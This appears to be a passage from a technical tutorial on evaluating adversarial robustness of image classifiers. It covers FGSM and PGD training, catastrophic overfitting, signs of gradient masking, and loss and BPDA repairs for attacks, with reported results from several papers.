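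Wong and colleagues had set out to show that FGSM can train robust networks at a fraction of the cost of PGD. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, changing only the start and the step size, and tested them with 50 steps of PGD from 10 random starts:

| FGSM examples used in training | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Start at the image, step 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
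| Random start, step 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| Random start, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| Random start, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |

The last row shows that a random start isn't enough. A step of 16/255 takes every pixel with a nonzero gradient to the edge of the budget, wherever it started, so the network trains only on changes of exactly ±8/255, as it does in the first row. Wong and colleagues concluded that the training examples need to cover the whole permitted range of changes.

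That could also explain an earlier failure. Tramèr and colleagues had trained an MNIST network on their random-start examples, in which each pixel ends up changed by 0 or by the full budget. The network correctly classified over 90% of such examples but only 18.0% of PGD examples. A random start worked better in *Bilateral Adversarial Training* (2018), where it made networks trained on one-step examples "quite robust" and prevented label leaking.

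The robustness in the second and third rows appears to be real. On small MNIST networks, Wong and colleagues could compute the exact robust accuracy at a budget of 0.1, and it was 96.8% after FGSM training with a random start and 96.7% after PGD training. A network trained on FGSM examples therefore does not necessarily have misleading gradients.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, measure how far the loss bends by comparing gradients at two points. Their gradient alignment is the average cosine similarity between the input gradient at the image and the gradient at a random point η away, within the budget:

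$$\mathbb{E}_{\eta}\Big[\cos\big(\nabla_x L(x,y),\;\nabla_x L(x+\eta,y)\big)\Big].$$

If the loss is linear in the pixels, the alignment is 1. In the one-pixel case, the two slopes have the same sign 41% of the time and opposite signs 59% of the time, so the alignment is −0.18. The alignment doesn't depend on the gradient's length, so making the gradient small can't improve it.

Their training method, GradAlign, adds a penalty for low alignment, and they report that it prevents the collapse even at larger budgets. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) reproduces benchmark results for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, in which networks trained with GradAlign kept an accuracy of 47.99% under AutoAttack. Plain FGSM training gave 37.28%, and FGSM with a random start gave 43.09%. The random-start result had a standard deviation of 5.33 points between runs, which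 suggests that the random start isn't reliable. The benchmark keeps the version of each network that did best against 10-step PGD on held-out images, so the figure for plain FGSM comes from before the collapse.

Pan also recorded the collapse itself in fine detail. Accuracy under 10-step PGD on held-out images fell from 45% to 0.5% within a single epoch, or pass through the training data. In a rerun that saved the network every 100 batches, these were the values on either side of the break:

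| | Before | 100 batches later |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, no attack | 73% | 80% |
| Accuracy under 10-step PGD | 44% | 11% |
| Cosine between the FGSM and PGD directions | 0.82 | 0.00 |

Accuracy on ordinary images improved while robustness disappeared. The cosine started falling 200 to 300 batches before PGD accuracy did, but a check once per epoch would miss the gap.

A weak version of PGD, with three steps of 2/255, also overestimated robustness. Measured robust accuracy rose to 86% under this attack while the 10-step version was breaking the network. In one of Pan's other runs, accuracy under even 10-step PGD stayed high on the held-out images after the network had lost its robustness on the test set. Replacing FGSM with PGD does little to prevent this error unless the tester also checks that the number of steps is large enough.

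Pan's explanation is that the training loss barely changes when robustness collapses, so training does almost nothing to move the weights back. Moving the weights in a straight line from a robust average of recent weights to the collapsed ones changed the training loss by no more than 7.5% of its level, but removed 69% to 77% of the robustness. Pan resets the weights to the average whenever PGD accuracy drops by more than 8 points. None of four CIFAR-10 runs with this reset ended in collapse, although with so few runs the true collapse rate could still be as high as 53%. The reset can't fix plain FGSM training, because there the average loses its robustness too.

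Other recent work looks at what the network has learned. The thesis *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) found training images for which the attack step lowers the loss, as in the one-pixel case. A few of these appeared before the collapse, and a penalty designed to suppress them prevented it. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, a pattern someone plants in training data so that a network responds to it later. On this account, the FGSM change becomes the trigger, much as in label leaking.

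*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) instead connects the collapse to the loss of features that several classes share. Its measure of how much the network uses such features dropped to 2.1 as robust accuracy fell to near zero. This doesn't establish that losing the features caused the collapse, since both could follow from the same change in the weights.

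### A front end that hardly changes the image

Misleading gradients can also arise without FGSM training. In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) put a small convolutional denoiser in front of an ordinary image classifier. The denoiser was fully differentiable and had a skip connection, which adds the input back to the network's output and normally helps gradients to flow. The researchers froze the classifier and trained only the denoiser, on PGD examples, for at most one epoch and at a tiny learning rate. The trained denoiser passed images through almost unchanged.

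They tested the combination at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet, with samples of 500 and 200 images. ViT is a vision transformer. The PGD attack took 50 steps from each of five random starts, and "AutoAttack gradients" means AutoAttack without Square Attack:

| Classifier with front end | No attack | PGD | AutoAttack gradients | Square Attack | BPDA variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 91% | 88% | 75% | 1% | 0% |
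| ViT, CIFAR-10 | 97% | 96% | 85% | 1% | 0% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 70% | 68% | 28% | 2% | 0% |
| ViT, ImageNet | 82% | 79% | 48% | 21% | 0% |

The classifiers behind the front end had no defence, and PGD alone reduced their accuracy to nearly zero. The BPDA variant ran PGD on the whole model but took its gradients only from the classifier. With only 10 steps per start, it made the model misclassify almost every image.

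A simple calculation shows how a function can leave an image nearly unchanged but ruin its gradient. Suppose that a front end replaces each pixel value *v* with

$$v + 0.002\,\sin(1000v).$$

No pixel moves by more than 0.002, about half of one stored pixel level. But the slope of this function is 1 + 2cos(1000*v*), which ranges from −1 to 3. The slope is negative over a third of the range, which gives the gradient the wrong sign there. An attack that takes very small steps would also get stuck, because the function has a local peak about every 0.006. An attacker who treats the slope as 1 recovers the classifier's own gradient. Boytsov and colleagues' front end may not contain ripples like these, but the example shows that a front end can be differentiable and close to the identity and still mask gradients.

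They checked for numerical faults and found none. The masking was stronger with classifiers that had already been adversarially trained. With a classifier trained at a budget of 2/255, the combined model's accuracy was 95.2% without an attack and 92.4% after all of AutoAttack's gradient attacks at 8/255. Square Attack reduced accuracy to 41.0%, and adversarial examples made on the classifier without its front end reduced it to 15.2%.

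Their front end was trained on PGD examples, so training on stronger attacks doesn't rule out gradient masking either. One plausible reason is that such a small adjustment to the input couldn't make a frozen classifier robust but could make PGD fail.

### Randomized classifiers

Some classifiers make random choices every time they run, such as how to resize the image or which of several networks to use. FGSM computes the gradient for one set of these choices, but the classifier makes new ones when it labels the attacked image.

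Suppose a defence chooses at random between two linear classifiers each time it classifies an image. Their weights are (3, −1) and (−1, 3), and both give a positive image a score of 0.15. With a budget of 0.1, FGSM on the first classifier darkens the first pixel and brightens the second. This lowers the first classifier's score to −0.25 but raises the second's to 0.55, so the attacked image fools the defence only half the time. Darkening both pixels lowers both scores to −0.05 and fools the defence every time. FGSM finds this attack when it uses the average of the two gradients, but not when it uses either gradient alone, which is why attackers commonly average many gradients.

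Noise has a similar effect on individual pixels. If a pixel's gradient is normally distributed across draws with a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1, a single draw has the right sign only 54% of the time. If every pixel were like this, FGSM would on average raise the loss by about 8% as much as the correct signs would.

How much this matters in practice depends on how different the draws are. Boytsov and colleagues built a defence that picks one of three undefended ResNet-18 networks at random, and ordinary PGD without averaging still cut its CIFAR-10 accuracy to 2%. The three networks shared an architecture, so the same changes fooled them all. The researchers then combined three different architectures, each with adversarial training and no front end, and got these accuracies at 8/255:

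| Training budget | PGD on each network separately, average | PGD on the random mixture | AutoAttack with averaged gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 30% | 64% | 29% |
| 4/255 | 47% | 67% | 42% |
| 8/255 | 52% | 64% | 47% |

Under ordinary PGD, mixing the networks trained at 2/255 seems to more than double their robustness, but the whole gain disappears when the attack averages the gradients. The mixture trained at 8/255 looks better than the one trained at 2/255 only when the attack uses this averaging.

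Averaging gradients doesn't help if each one is misleading. The researchers made a random mixture of three models, each with the differentiable front end and a classifier trained at 2/255. Accuracy was 90.8% against AutoAttack's averaged gradients and Square Attack together, but examples made without the front ends reduced it to 18.2%. Square Attack had done well against a single model, but it compares the classifier's outputs before and after each change, and the random choice of model makes those comparisons unreliable.

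## Telling a failed attack from a robust classifier

When FGSM leaves most images correctly classified, a tester has to work out whether the attack failed or the classifier is robust. Some checks use only the gradient that FGSM has already computed, while others run the classifier thousands of times per image. It makes sense to start with the checks that need the least computation, since a fault in the gradient also makes most of the later attacks fail.

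Before any of this, it is worth running the same attack code on a similar undefended network, as Carlini and colleagues recommend. If the attack fails there too, the code is probably at fault.

### Inspecting the gradient

A tester can record three figures for the whole test set with almost no extra work: the share of images whose gradient is zero for every feature, the share of features whose gradient sign is zero in the remaining images, and the share of features that FGSM changed. The tester can also use the last figure to detect problems outside the gradient, such as Captum's cut-off.

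If an image's gradient is all zeros, the attack's failure on that image is not evidence of robustness. Zeros for individual features can be correct, such as those for border pixels that the classifier crops out, but zeros in the middle of a digit are suspicious. Nonzero entries can still have the wrong signs if the network is very confident, so the tester should record the logit margins too. Computing the gradient twice for the same image shows whether randomness in the classifier affects the gradient.

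The next thing to find out is whether the gradient is correct. A finite-difference test moves the image a short distance η in some direction *v*, then the same distance the opposite way, and measures the slope of the loss between the two points:

$$\frac{L(x+\eta v,\,y)-L(x-\eta v,\,y)}{2\eta} \approx \sum_i v_i\, g_i .$$

The right-hand side is the slope that the gradient predicts. Checking each direction takes two forward passes. If the two slopes have different signs, or differ by a large fraction of their size, the gradient may be wrong.

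The measured slope depends on the size of the step. In the one-pixel example, where the loss changes by −*d* + 200*d*³, the gradient is −1. A step of 0.01 gives a slope of −0.98, close to the gradient, but a step of 0.1, the full budget, gives +1. FGSM fails because it follows the gradient, which has the wrong sign for a step that large. In the two-pixel classifier with a quantizer, a step of 0.01 gives a slope of 0, the same as the useless gradient. A step of 0.1 on the first pixel gives −0.71, a slope that the smaller step missed because of the quantizer. A tester should try at least one very small step and one close to ε.

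When a network is very confident, its loss rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic, so the finite-difference slope of the loss is zero too. Measuring the slope of the logit margin instead avoids this problem. The loss always falls as the margin rises, so the two slopes should have opposite signs. In the earlier two-pixel network with a margin of 20, brightening the first pixel raises the margin, but the computed gradient of the loss for that pixel is also positive, so one of the two signs must be wrong.

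In *DRIFT*, Guesmi and Shafique (2025) used finite differences to rule out gradient masking in their own defence. The defence passes each image through one of four small filters, picked at random, before it reaches an ordinary ImageNet classifier. They trained the filters so that their gradients point in different directions. On a vision transformer, they compared the slope predicted by the gradient with the slope measured by finite differences, using 10 random directions of length 1 per image and steps of 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001. The median gradient length was 1.67, and the median mismatch between the two slopes was between 0.005 and 0.008. They concluded that the gradients were informative.

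The mismatch is small, but the slope it should be compared with is also small. At this transformer's usual input size, an image holds 150,528 values, and a random direction is almost at right angles to any given gradient. The typical slope along it would be about 1.67/√150,528, or 0.004. Software that returned zero for every gradient would therefore have produced a mismatch of about 0.004 and passed. Testing along the direction in which FGSM moves the image would be much better, because the predicted slope there is probably hundreds of times larger.

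Guesmi and Shafique also took these gradients through a stand-in that ignores the filters, although the filters are differentiable. PGD left accuracy at 64.17% with that stand-in and 56.74% with the filters' own gradients, so the check didn't examine the gradient that gave the stronger attack. They also plotted the loss around an image and found a smooth, nearly flat surface, but the plot extends only 3/255 along two directions of length 1. A change of 4/255 to every value has a straight-line length of about 6.1, so the plot covers roughly 0.2% of that distance.

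### Five warning signs

The remaining checks compare attacks with one another. Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest masked gradients, because none of them should occur if the attacks are working properly:

1. A one-step attack does better than an iterative one. An iterative attack can take the same step and then improve on it, so it has probably got stuck at a local peak of the loss.
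2. A black-box attack does better than a white-box one. A white-box attacker can do everything that a black-box attacker can, and also has the gradients.
3. An attack with no budget limit falls short of 100% success. Such an attack could turn the image into one from another class.
4. Random sampling finds adversarial examples where a gradient-based attack finds none. Guessing, even with 100,000 samples or more, shouldn't beat a useful gradient.
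5. A larger budget doesn't raise the success rate. It permits every change that the smaller budget permits, and more.

They add that these signs may not cover every case of masking. The first, third and fifth signs must also be interpreted carefully with FGSM, because it tries only one full-sized change at each budget and so can miss an adversarial example at 16/255 that it found at 8/255.

### Raising the budget

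To look for the third and fifth signs, the tester repeats the attack at increasing budgets until the budget covers the whole input range. At a budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey. The classifier must then give them all the same label, which is right for only 10% of images if there are ten equally common classes. At a budget of 1, accuracy should fall to zero. If it stays above zero, as it did for some of the ballot-mark classifiers, the attack has failed.

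PGD should pass this test, but FGSM need not. At a budget of 1, FGSM leaves every pixel with a nonzero gradient entry fully black or white, and the network may still label the resulting image correctly. If accuracy under FGSM levels off or rises as the budget grows, FGSM is therefore missing adversarial examples, which can happen even when PGD can find them.

In *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, Gomes (2022) trained a CIFAR-10 network on FGSM examples at 16/255. The network's accuracy was 71.0% on unchanged images, 77.0% after FGSM at 8/255 and 88.5% after FGSM at 16/255. FGSM must have turned some wrong answers into right ones, much as in label leaking. PGD reduced the network's accuracy to 0% at both budgets.

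Raising the perturbation budget is a useless test if it stops too early. Guesmi and Shafique stopped at 20/255, where 58.62% of images were still classified correctly against an attacker who ignored the filters.

Reducing accuracy to 0% with no budget limit is only a minimum requirement for an attack. Gomes suspected six networks of gradient masking, and PGD with no budget limit still reduced five of them to 0% accuracy and the sixth to 4%.

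### Noise, PGD and black-box attacks

Randomly adding or subtracting ε once for every feature gives a baseline that takes little compute. In the linear classifier with 784 pixels, FGSM shifted the score by 9.8, while random noise typically shifted it by 0.35. If FGSM does no better than noise on a real network, the gradient signs it uses contain almost no useful information.

A fuller search for the fourth warning sign takes far more samples. Carlini and colleagues suggest a few hundred thousand for each of about a hundred images. If this search finds nothing, that is little evidence that the classifier is robust. For example, if an image in the same linear classifier has a margin of 4.9, FGSM would fool the classifier with just over half its budget, but random noise would have to shift the score by 14 times the typical amount.

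Each PGD step takes one forward and one backward pass. Carlini and colleagues recommend comparing attacks image by image, because two attacks that each break half the images may break different halves. If FGSM breaks an image that PGD doesn't, that suggests a problem with the PGD run. If PGD breaks many more images than FGSM, the FGSM score is a poor estimate of robustness, whether or not the network has a defence. In Gomes's tests, an undefended ResNet-18 kept 43.0% accuracy under FGSM and 0% under PGD.

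PGD also needs enough steps. If doubling the number of steps fools the classifier on more images, the attack hadn't converged. On CIFAR-10 or ImageNet at 8/255, Carlini and colleagues expect 100 to 1,000 steps to be enough in most cases, but they know of a case that needed a million. For a randomized classifier, the number of gradients averaged at each step also matters. On DRIFT's vision transformer at 4/255, accuracy under attack was 57.62% with 5 gradients per step, the number used in Guesmi and Shafique's main results, but fell to 44.39% with 10 and 38.57% with 20.

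An attack can also stop improving because it is stuck. Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger (2021), in *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, attacked MNIST networks trained with differential privacy, which protects the training data by capping each example's influence on the weights and adding random noise. At a budget of 0.3, PGD reached 100% success with most settings, but on one architecture with a lot of noise and a high cap, it levelled off below 100% after about 10 steps. A tester who doubled the steps from 20 to 40 in that case would have seen almost no change and concluded that PGD had converged. Earlier researchers had interpreted similar results as robustness, but Boenisch and colleagues think gradient masking may explain them.

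Black-box attacks come last because they can need more than 100,000 runs of the classifier per image. They can reveal gradient masking that gradient attacks miss, as Square Attack did with the differentiable front end. But they often fail on randomized classifiers, so a low success rate on one is not evidence that it is robust.

Small differences in accuracy between attacks may also be due to chance. Gomes trained a network on PGD examples at 16/255. It kept 38.0% accuracy under PGD and 36.0% under SPSA, a black-box attack that estimates slopes from the classifier's outputs. Gomes found no other sign of masking. The scores are all multiples of 0.5%, which suggests about 200 test images, so the two-point gap is probably a difference of four images.

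### Indicators of attack failure

Comparing final scores can show that an attack failed without showing why. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, look for the cause in the attack's own run. They define six indicators, each with a suggested repair:

| Indicator | Trigger | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is all zeros or the software returns an error | Replace the faulty part's derivative, or attack the logits |
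| Unstable predictions | The loss differs by 10% or more, on average, at 100 random points within a distance of 0.001 | Average over many gradients |
| Silent success | The attack finds an adversarial example on the way but returns a later image that isn't one | Keep the best image found |
| Incomplete optimization | The last 10 steps account for at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | More steps or larger ones |
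| Transfer failure | The image fools the substitute model but not the real one | Include the whole defence in the attack |
| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even without a budget limit | A different loss |

The tester computes the first two on ten images before the attack and checks the next three afterwards. If the attack still fails and none of these has triggered, the tester tries the unconstrained attack on ten images. Silent success affected the PGD code in four widely used libraries (Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks), which returned the last image instead of the best one.

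Pintor and colleagues tested the indicators on 100 images per model. None triggered on an undefended network, which had a robust accuracy of 0%, or on an adversarially trained one, which had 48%. Seven other defences each triggered at least two:

| Defence | Indicators triggered | Accuracy, original attack | Accuracy after repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | Unavailable gradients, unconstrained failure | 95% | 1% |
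| Layers that keep only the *k* largest outputs | Unstable predictions, silent success, incomplete optimization, unconstrained failure | 67% | 9% |
| Random image transformations | Unstable predictions, silent success, incomplete optimization | 32% | 0% |
| Ensemble trained for diversity | Incomplete optimization, unconstrained failure | 48% | 0% |
| Adversarial-example detector | Incomplete optimization, unconstrained failure | 77% | 1% |
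| JPEG compression | Unavailable gradients, transfer failure | 74% | 1% |
| Extra class for rejected inputs | Incomplete optimization, unconstrained failure | 75% | 3% |

The repaired attack on the second defence still triggered two indicators, so even 9% is probably too high an estimate of its robust accuracy. Automatic attacks weren't a reliable substitute for the repairs. APGD with cross-entropy left distillation at 99% robust accuracy, while a logit loss brought it to 0%. On the detector, cross-entropy worked better, leaving 3% compared with 68% for the logit loss.

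These results show that the indicators work on known failures. Pintor and colleagues chose most of the defences because other researchers had already found errors in their evaluations. Two sound evaluations are too few to show how often the indicators raise a false alarm.

Checking only ten images can also miss a fault. If 5% of images have a zero gradient, a random sample of ten will contain none of them about 60% of the time. FGSM computes the gradient for every image anyway, so there is no reason to sample. The first two indicators can also miss a fault when the network is confident. At margins between about 16.6 and 88, the gradient isn't all zeros, so the first indicator doesn't detect the fault, and the second requires dividing by a loss that 32-bit code has rounded to zero.

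### Masking as a matter of degree

Gomes argues that masking comes in degrees and that a yes-or-no checklist can't compare networks. His preprint, which still contains drafting notes, tests five measures:

- the length of the input gradient
- the cosine similarity between the changes made by FGSM and by 10-step PGD
- the error in a straight-line prediction of the logit after the attack
- the cosine similarity between PGD's changes at successive steps
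- the agreement between the gradient at the image and at the nearest point where the predicted class changes

He found the two measures based on PGD the most useful and the last one the least. Some of his results for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with accuracies in %, were:

| Network | FGSM | PGD | SPSA | AutoAttack | FGSM–PGD cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended ResNet-18 | 43.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.06 |
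| Trained on PGD examples, 8/255 | 35.0 | 29.5 | 39.0 | 27.5 | 0.72 |
| Trained on FGSM examples, 8/255, after catastrophic overfitting | 73.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.07 |
| Trained on FGSM examples, 16/255 | 77.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.07 |
| Trained with capped weight updates | 54.0 | 11.5 | 41.0 | 0.0 | 0.12 |
| Feature Scatter, a form of adversarial training | 71.5 | 67.5 | 67.0 | 39.0 | 0.48 |

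A low cosine shows that FGSM and PGD move the image in very different directions, which is reason enough to distrust the FGSM score. It doesn't show that a defence is masking gradients, because the undefended network has as low a cosine as the two that learned to resist FGSM. Gomes also notes that cosine values depend on the architecture, so a tester needs a robust network of the same type for comparison.

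A high cosine is less informative, because PGD may be failing in the same way as FGSM. In the two-pixel network with the wrong signs, both attacks brighten both pixels, so the cosine is 1. Gomes judged the measure partly by how well it tracked the gap between FGSM and PGD accuracy. The cosine and the gap both come from the same two attacks, so some correlation is inevitable, which weakens this evidence.

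A gradient far from zero can still be misleading, which limits checks like Guesmi and Shafique's. The network trained on FGSM examples at 16/255 had the longest average gradient, at 0.74, compared with 0.02 for the one trained on PGD examples at 8/255.

Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, tested whether the path of a PGD attack reveals how robust a network is. The study used Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey images of clothing, and recorded the loss, the gradient and the predicted class at each of 20 steps for 3,000 images per network. One network had trained on PGD examples at a budget of 0.1 and another at 0.2. Their accuracies under PGD were:

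| Training budget | Tested at 0.1 | Tested at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 72.98% | 8.35% |
| 0.2 | 75.26% | 68.24% |

The average loss at the end of the attack was similar for the two networks, at 0.388 and 0.440. Durgule concludes that loss curves don't reliably distinguish robust networks from weaker ones. But the study compares loss curves from attacks at 0.1 with accuracies at 0.2. The two networks' accuracies are also close at 0.1, so similar losses there are to be expected.

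The gradient results are a stronger reason for caution. At the start of the attack, the average cosine similarity between successive gradients was 0.758 for the network trained at 0.1 but only 0.198 for the one trained at 0.2, which did better at both budgets. Either low alignment is compatible with robustness, or PGD overstated the second network's robustness. The study did not use a black-box attack or AutoAttack, which could settle this, and it included no network known to mask its gradients. Durgule recommends recording how many steps each image survives, which did separate the networks. That measure is closely related to robust accuracy, since the images that survive every step are the ones a single PGD run counts as robust.

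### From symptom to next test

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Error or missing gradient | A step outside the framework, or one with no derivative | A smooth stand-in for that step |
| All-zero gradient | Rounding, a tree, or a very confident network | Check the logit margins, then attack the logits or use a stand-in |
| Nonzero gradient, margins above 16.6 | Rounding in the softmax | 64-bit arithmetic or a logit loss |
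| Wrong slope at a very small step | Numerical error, a poor stand-in or randomness | Repeat in 64-bit with the randomness fixed |
| Right slope at a small step, wrong at a step near ε | A curved or rippled loss | PGD with random starts, or the gradient without the front end |
| Gradient changes between runs | Random choices in the classifier | Average more gradients until accuracy stops falling |
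| FGSM accuracy rises with the budget | Overshooting or label leaking | PGD, attacking only correctly classified images |
| PGD accuracy above zero at a budget of 1 | A stuck attack or an error in the code | A different loss, then the same code on an undefended network |
| FGSM breaks images that PGD doesn't | Too few steps, a bad step size or silent success | More steps and restarts, keeping the best image |
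| Noise or a black-box attack breaks images that PGD doesn't | Masked gradients | Inspect those images and build an attack for the defence |

A symptom doesn't prove that the classifier is weak, as the ballot-mark network trained on Gray-B showed.

Passing every check doesn't prove robustness either. The checks can reveal a faulty gradient, a stalled attack or a disagreement between attacks, but they find nothing wrong if every attack runs smoothly and misses the same adversarial examples. The score is therefore still only an upper bound. Pintor and colleagues compare their indicators to software tests, which can find known kinds of bugs but can't show that a program has none. Carlini and colleagues call their own checklist "neither necessary nor sufficient" and expect some completely ineffective defences to satisfy all of it.

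Feature Scatter nearly passed these checks. Accuracies under PGD and SPSA were within half a point of each other, and PGD without a budget limit reduced accuracy to 0%, yet AutoAttack cut it from about 67% to 39.0%. The clearest hint that the earlier attacks had failed was that doubling the budget to 16/255 lowered accuracy under FGSM only from 71.5% to 71.0%, while another published defence in the same tests dropped from 66.5% to 49.0%.

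## Repairing the gradient

A tester who knows why FGSM's gradient is useless can usually compute a better one. The repairs change only how the attack computes its gradient. The tester still runs the attacked image through the original classifier, so a misclassification is as conclusive as one found without a repair.

### Losses that stay steep at high confidence

Cross-entropy goes flat because its gradient contains a factor of about e^(−m), where *m* is the logit margin. The simplest repair is to attack the logits directly with the logit-difference loss, also known as the C&W loss after Carlini and Wagner:

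$$L_{\mathrm{diff}} = \max_{i\neq y} z_i - z_y .$$

The margin loss, which is the highest logit among the wrong classes minus the correct class's logit, is negative while the classifier is right and positive once another class scores higher than the correct one. It contains no exponentials, so it doesn't flatten as confidence grows.

The two-pixel classifier multiplied by 200 gave the image (0.5, 0.4) logits of 60 and −60, and the computed cross-entropy gradient was exactly zero. The logit-difference loss has a gradient of (−400, 200) there, so FGSM with a budget of 0.25 produces (0.25, 0.65), and the class flips. The loss also corrects the gradient's signs in the two-pixel network where they were wrong at a margin of 20. For that network, the gradient is (1, 2) − (3, 1) = (−2, 1) at any margin, so FGSM correctly darkens the first pixel and brightens the second.

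The weakness of this loss is that it takes account of only one rival class. Croce and Hein's difference-of-logits ratio (DLR), which AutoAttack uses, brings in a third logit:

$$L_{\mathrm{DLR}} = -\,\frac{z_y - \max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}},$$

where π₁ and π₃ are the classes with the highest and third-highest logits. For the image of a 3 with logits 5, 2 and 1, the logit-difference loss is −3 and the DLR is −3/4. If training made all the logits 100 times larger, the logit-difference loss would be −300 but the DLR would still be −3/4.

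The DLR needs at least three classes because it uses the third-highest logit. With two classes, dividing by the gap between the only two logits wouldn't help, since the ratio would be −1 for every correctly classified image and its gradient would be zero. A tester can't use the DLR on a two-class problem such as the ballot marks. AutoAttack's targeted version also uses the fourth-highest logit, so it needs at least four classes.

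Another approach keeps cross-entropy but shrinks the logits first. Gupta and Ajanthan did this for binarized networks. Yu and colleagues describe a version called MIFPE, short for "minimize the impact of floating-point errors", which divides the logits by the gap between the two highest:

$$L_{\mathrm{MIFPE}} = \mathrm{CE}\!\left(\frac{T\,z}{\Delta},\,y\right), \qquad \Delta = z_{\pi_1}-z_{\pi_2}, \qquad T=1 .$$

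The software has to treat Δ as a constant when it computes the gradient. In the multiplied two-pixel classifier, Δ is 120, so the logits shrink to 0.5 and −0.5 and the gradient becomes (−0.90, 0.45). FGSM again produces (0.25, 0.65).

The 2023 version set *T* to 1 because that worked in experiments. Its 2025 successor, T-MIFPE, calculates the value. Yu and colleagues treat the worst rounding error as fixed, so the relative error is smallest when the useful part of the gradient is largest. With two classes, that means maximizing *T*/(1 + e^*T*), which happens at a *T* of about 1.28 but makes the gradient less than 4% larger than at *T* = 1. With more classes, the best value depends on all the logits, and T-MIFPE recalculates it at every step.

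They compared the losses using PGD with 100 steps. These are some of the resulting robust accuracies (in %), at budgets of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, 0.3 on MNIST and 4/255 on ImageNet:

| Defence and data | Cross-entropy | Logit difference | DLR | MIFPE | T-MIFPE | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural level sets, CIFAR-10 | 79.12 | 40.07 | 45.10 | 40.15 | 40.12 | 39.77 |
| Adversarial weight perturbation, CIFAR-10 | 63.18 | 60.51 | 60.60 | 60.10 | 60.09 | 60.04 |
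| MMA training, CIFAR-10 | 47.69 | 48.66 | 48.69 | 47.24 | 47.05 | 39.76 |
| PGD training, MNIST | 93.06 | 93.19 | 93.63 | 93.08 | 93.07 | 90.85 |
| Robustness library, ImageNet | 32.16 | 32.24 | 32.80 | 30.06 | 30.08 | 29.22 |

Changing the loss halved the first network's apparent robustness. On the other CIFAR-10 networks that Yu and colleagues tested at this budget, apparent robustness was 0.6 to 3.2 points lower with T-MIFPE than with cross-entropy. T-MIFPE beat MIFPE by at most 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and was slightly weaker on ImageNet. Both versions were marginally worse than cross-entropy on the PGD-trained MNIST network, according to the accuracies Yu and colleagues print, although they write that both always beat it.

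Rounding may not explain all of these gains, because shrinking the logits also changes how much weight the loss gives to each rival class. Running cross-entropy in 64-bit arithmetic would help separate the two effects, but the main comparison doesn't include that. None of the results are for FGSM. A better loss can also leave a large error, as it did on the MMA network, where AutoAttack found another 7 points of vulnerability.

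### Higher precision and corrected cross-entropy

A tester who wants to keep ordinary cross-entropy can compute it in 64-bit arithmetic. For margins between about 16.6 and 36.7, converting the logits to 64-bit numbers before computing the loss is usually enough. This gives the correct gradient signs for the two-pixel network at a margin of 20.

For the multiplied classifier, whose margin is 120, converting only the logits to 64 bits doesn't work. The loss gets a nonzero gradient, but backpropagation converts it back to 32 bits as it enters the network, which rounds it to zero. The whole network has to run in 64-bit arithmetic, which is much slower on most graphics chips. Even then, the correct class's entry rounds to zero when the margin is above 36.7, so the signs can still be wrong.

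In their October 2026 paper, Barron and colleagues correct cross-entropy itself. Standard code computes the correct class's entry using the left-hand side of this equation, and theirs uses the right-hand side:

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-m}} - 1 \;=\; -\frac{e^{-m}}{1+e^{-m}} .$$

The two sides are equal in exact arithmetic, but on the left, e^(−m) is lost to rounding when the computer adds it to 1. On the right, it remains in the numerator even if the denominator rounds to 1. The corrected code writes the loss in terms of the differences between each other class's logit and the correct class's logit. Automatic differentiation then makes the correct class's entry in the gradient equal to minus the sum of the other entries.

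At a margin of 20, this gives the two-pixel network a gradient of about (−4.1 × 10⁻⁹, 2.1 × 10⁻⁹), which has the right signs. Captum's FGSM would still leave the image unchanged, because both entries are below its cut-off.

The correction works only up to a margin of about 88, where e^(−m) becomes too small for 32-bit arithmetic. It would repair the gradient for the ballot swatch with a margin of 36.6 but not reliably for the one with a margin of 97.8. That swatch still needs a logit loss or rescaled logits, and so does the multiplied two-pixel classifier. The code Barron and colleagues first published could return invalid gradients when the logits were extreme, so anyone who copied it early should check the version.

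### A smooth stand-in for a step

Changing the loss cannot restore a gradient that rounding has removed before the image reaches the network. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), introduced by Athalye and colleagues, instead treats the rounding as if it had a nonzero slope when computing the gradient.

In its simplest form, BPDA assumes that a preprocessor *q* hardly changes the image. A function that returns nearly the same values as it receives resembles the identity function, which has a slope of 1, so the attack uses 1 as the missing slope. If *f* is the loss of the network behind the preprocessor, then

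$$\nabla_x f(q(x)) \approx \nabla_u f(u)\,\big|_{u=q(x)} .$$

For the two-pixel classifier that rounds to multiples of 0.05, the attack is:

```
u     = q(x)                                # the real quantizer
loss  = cross_entropy(logits(u), y)         # the real classifier
g     = gradient of loss with respect to u
x_adv = clip(x + epsilon * sign(g), 0, 1)
label = predict(q(x_adv))                   # the real quantizer again
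```

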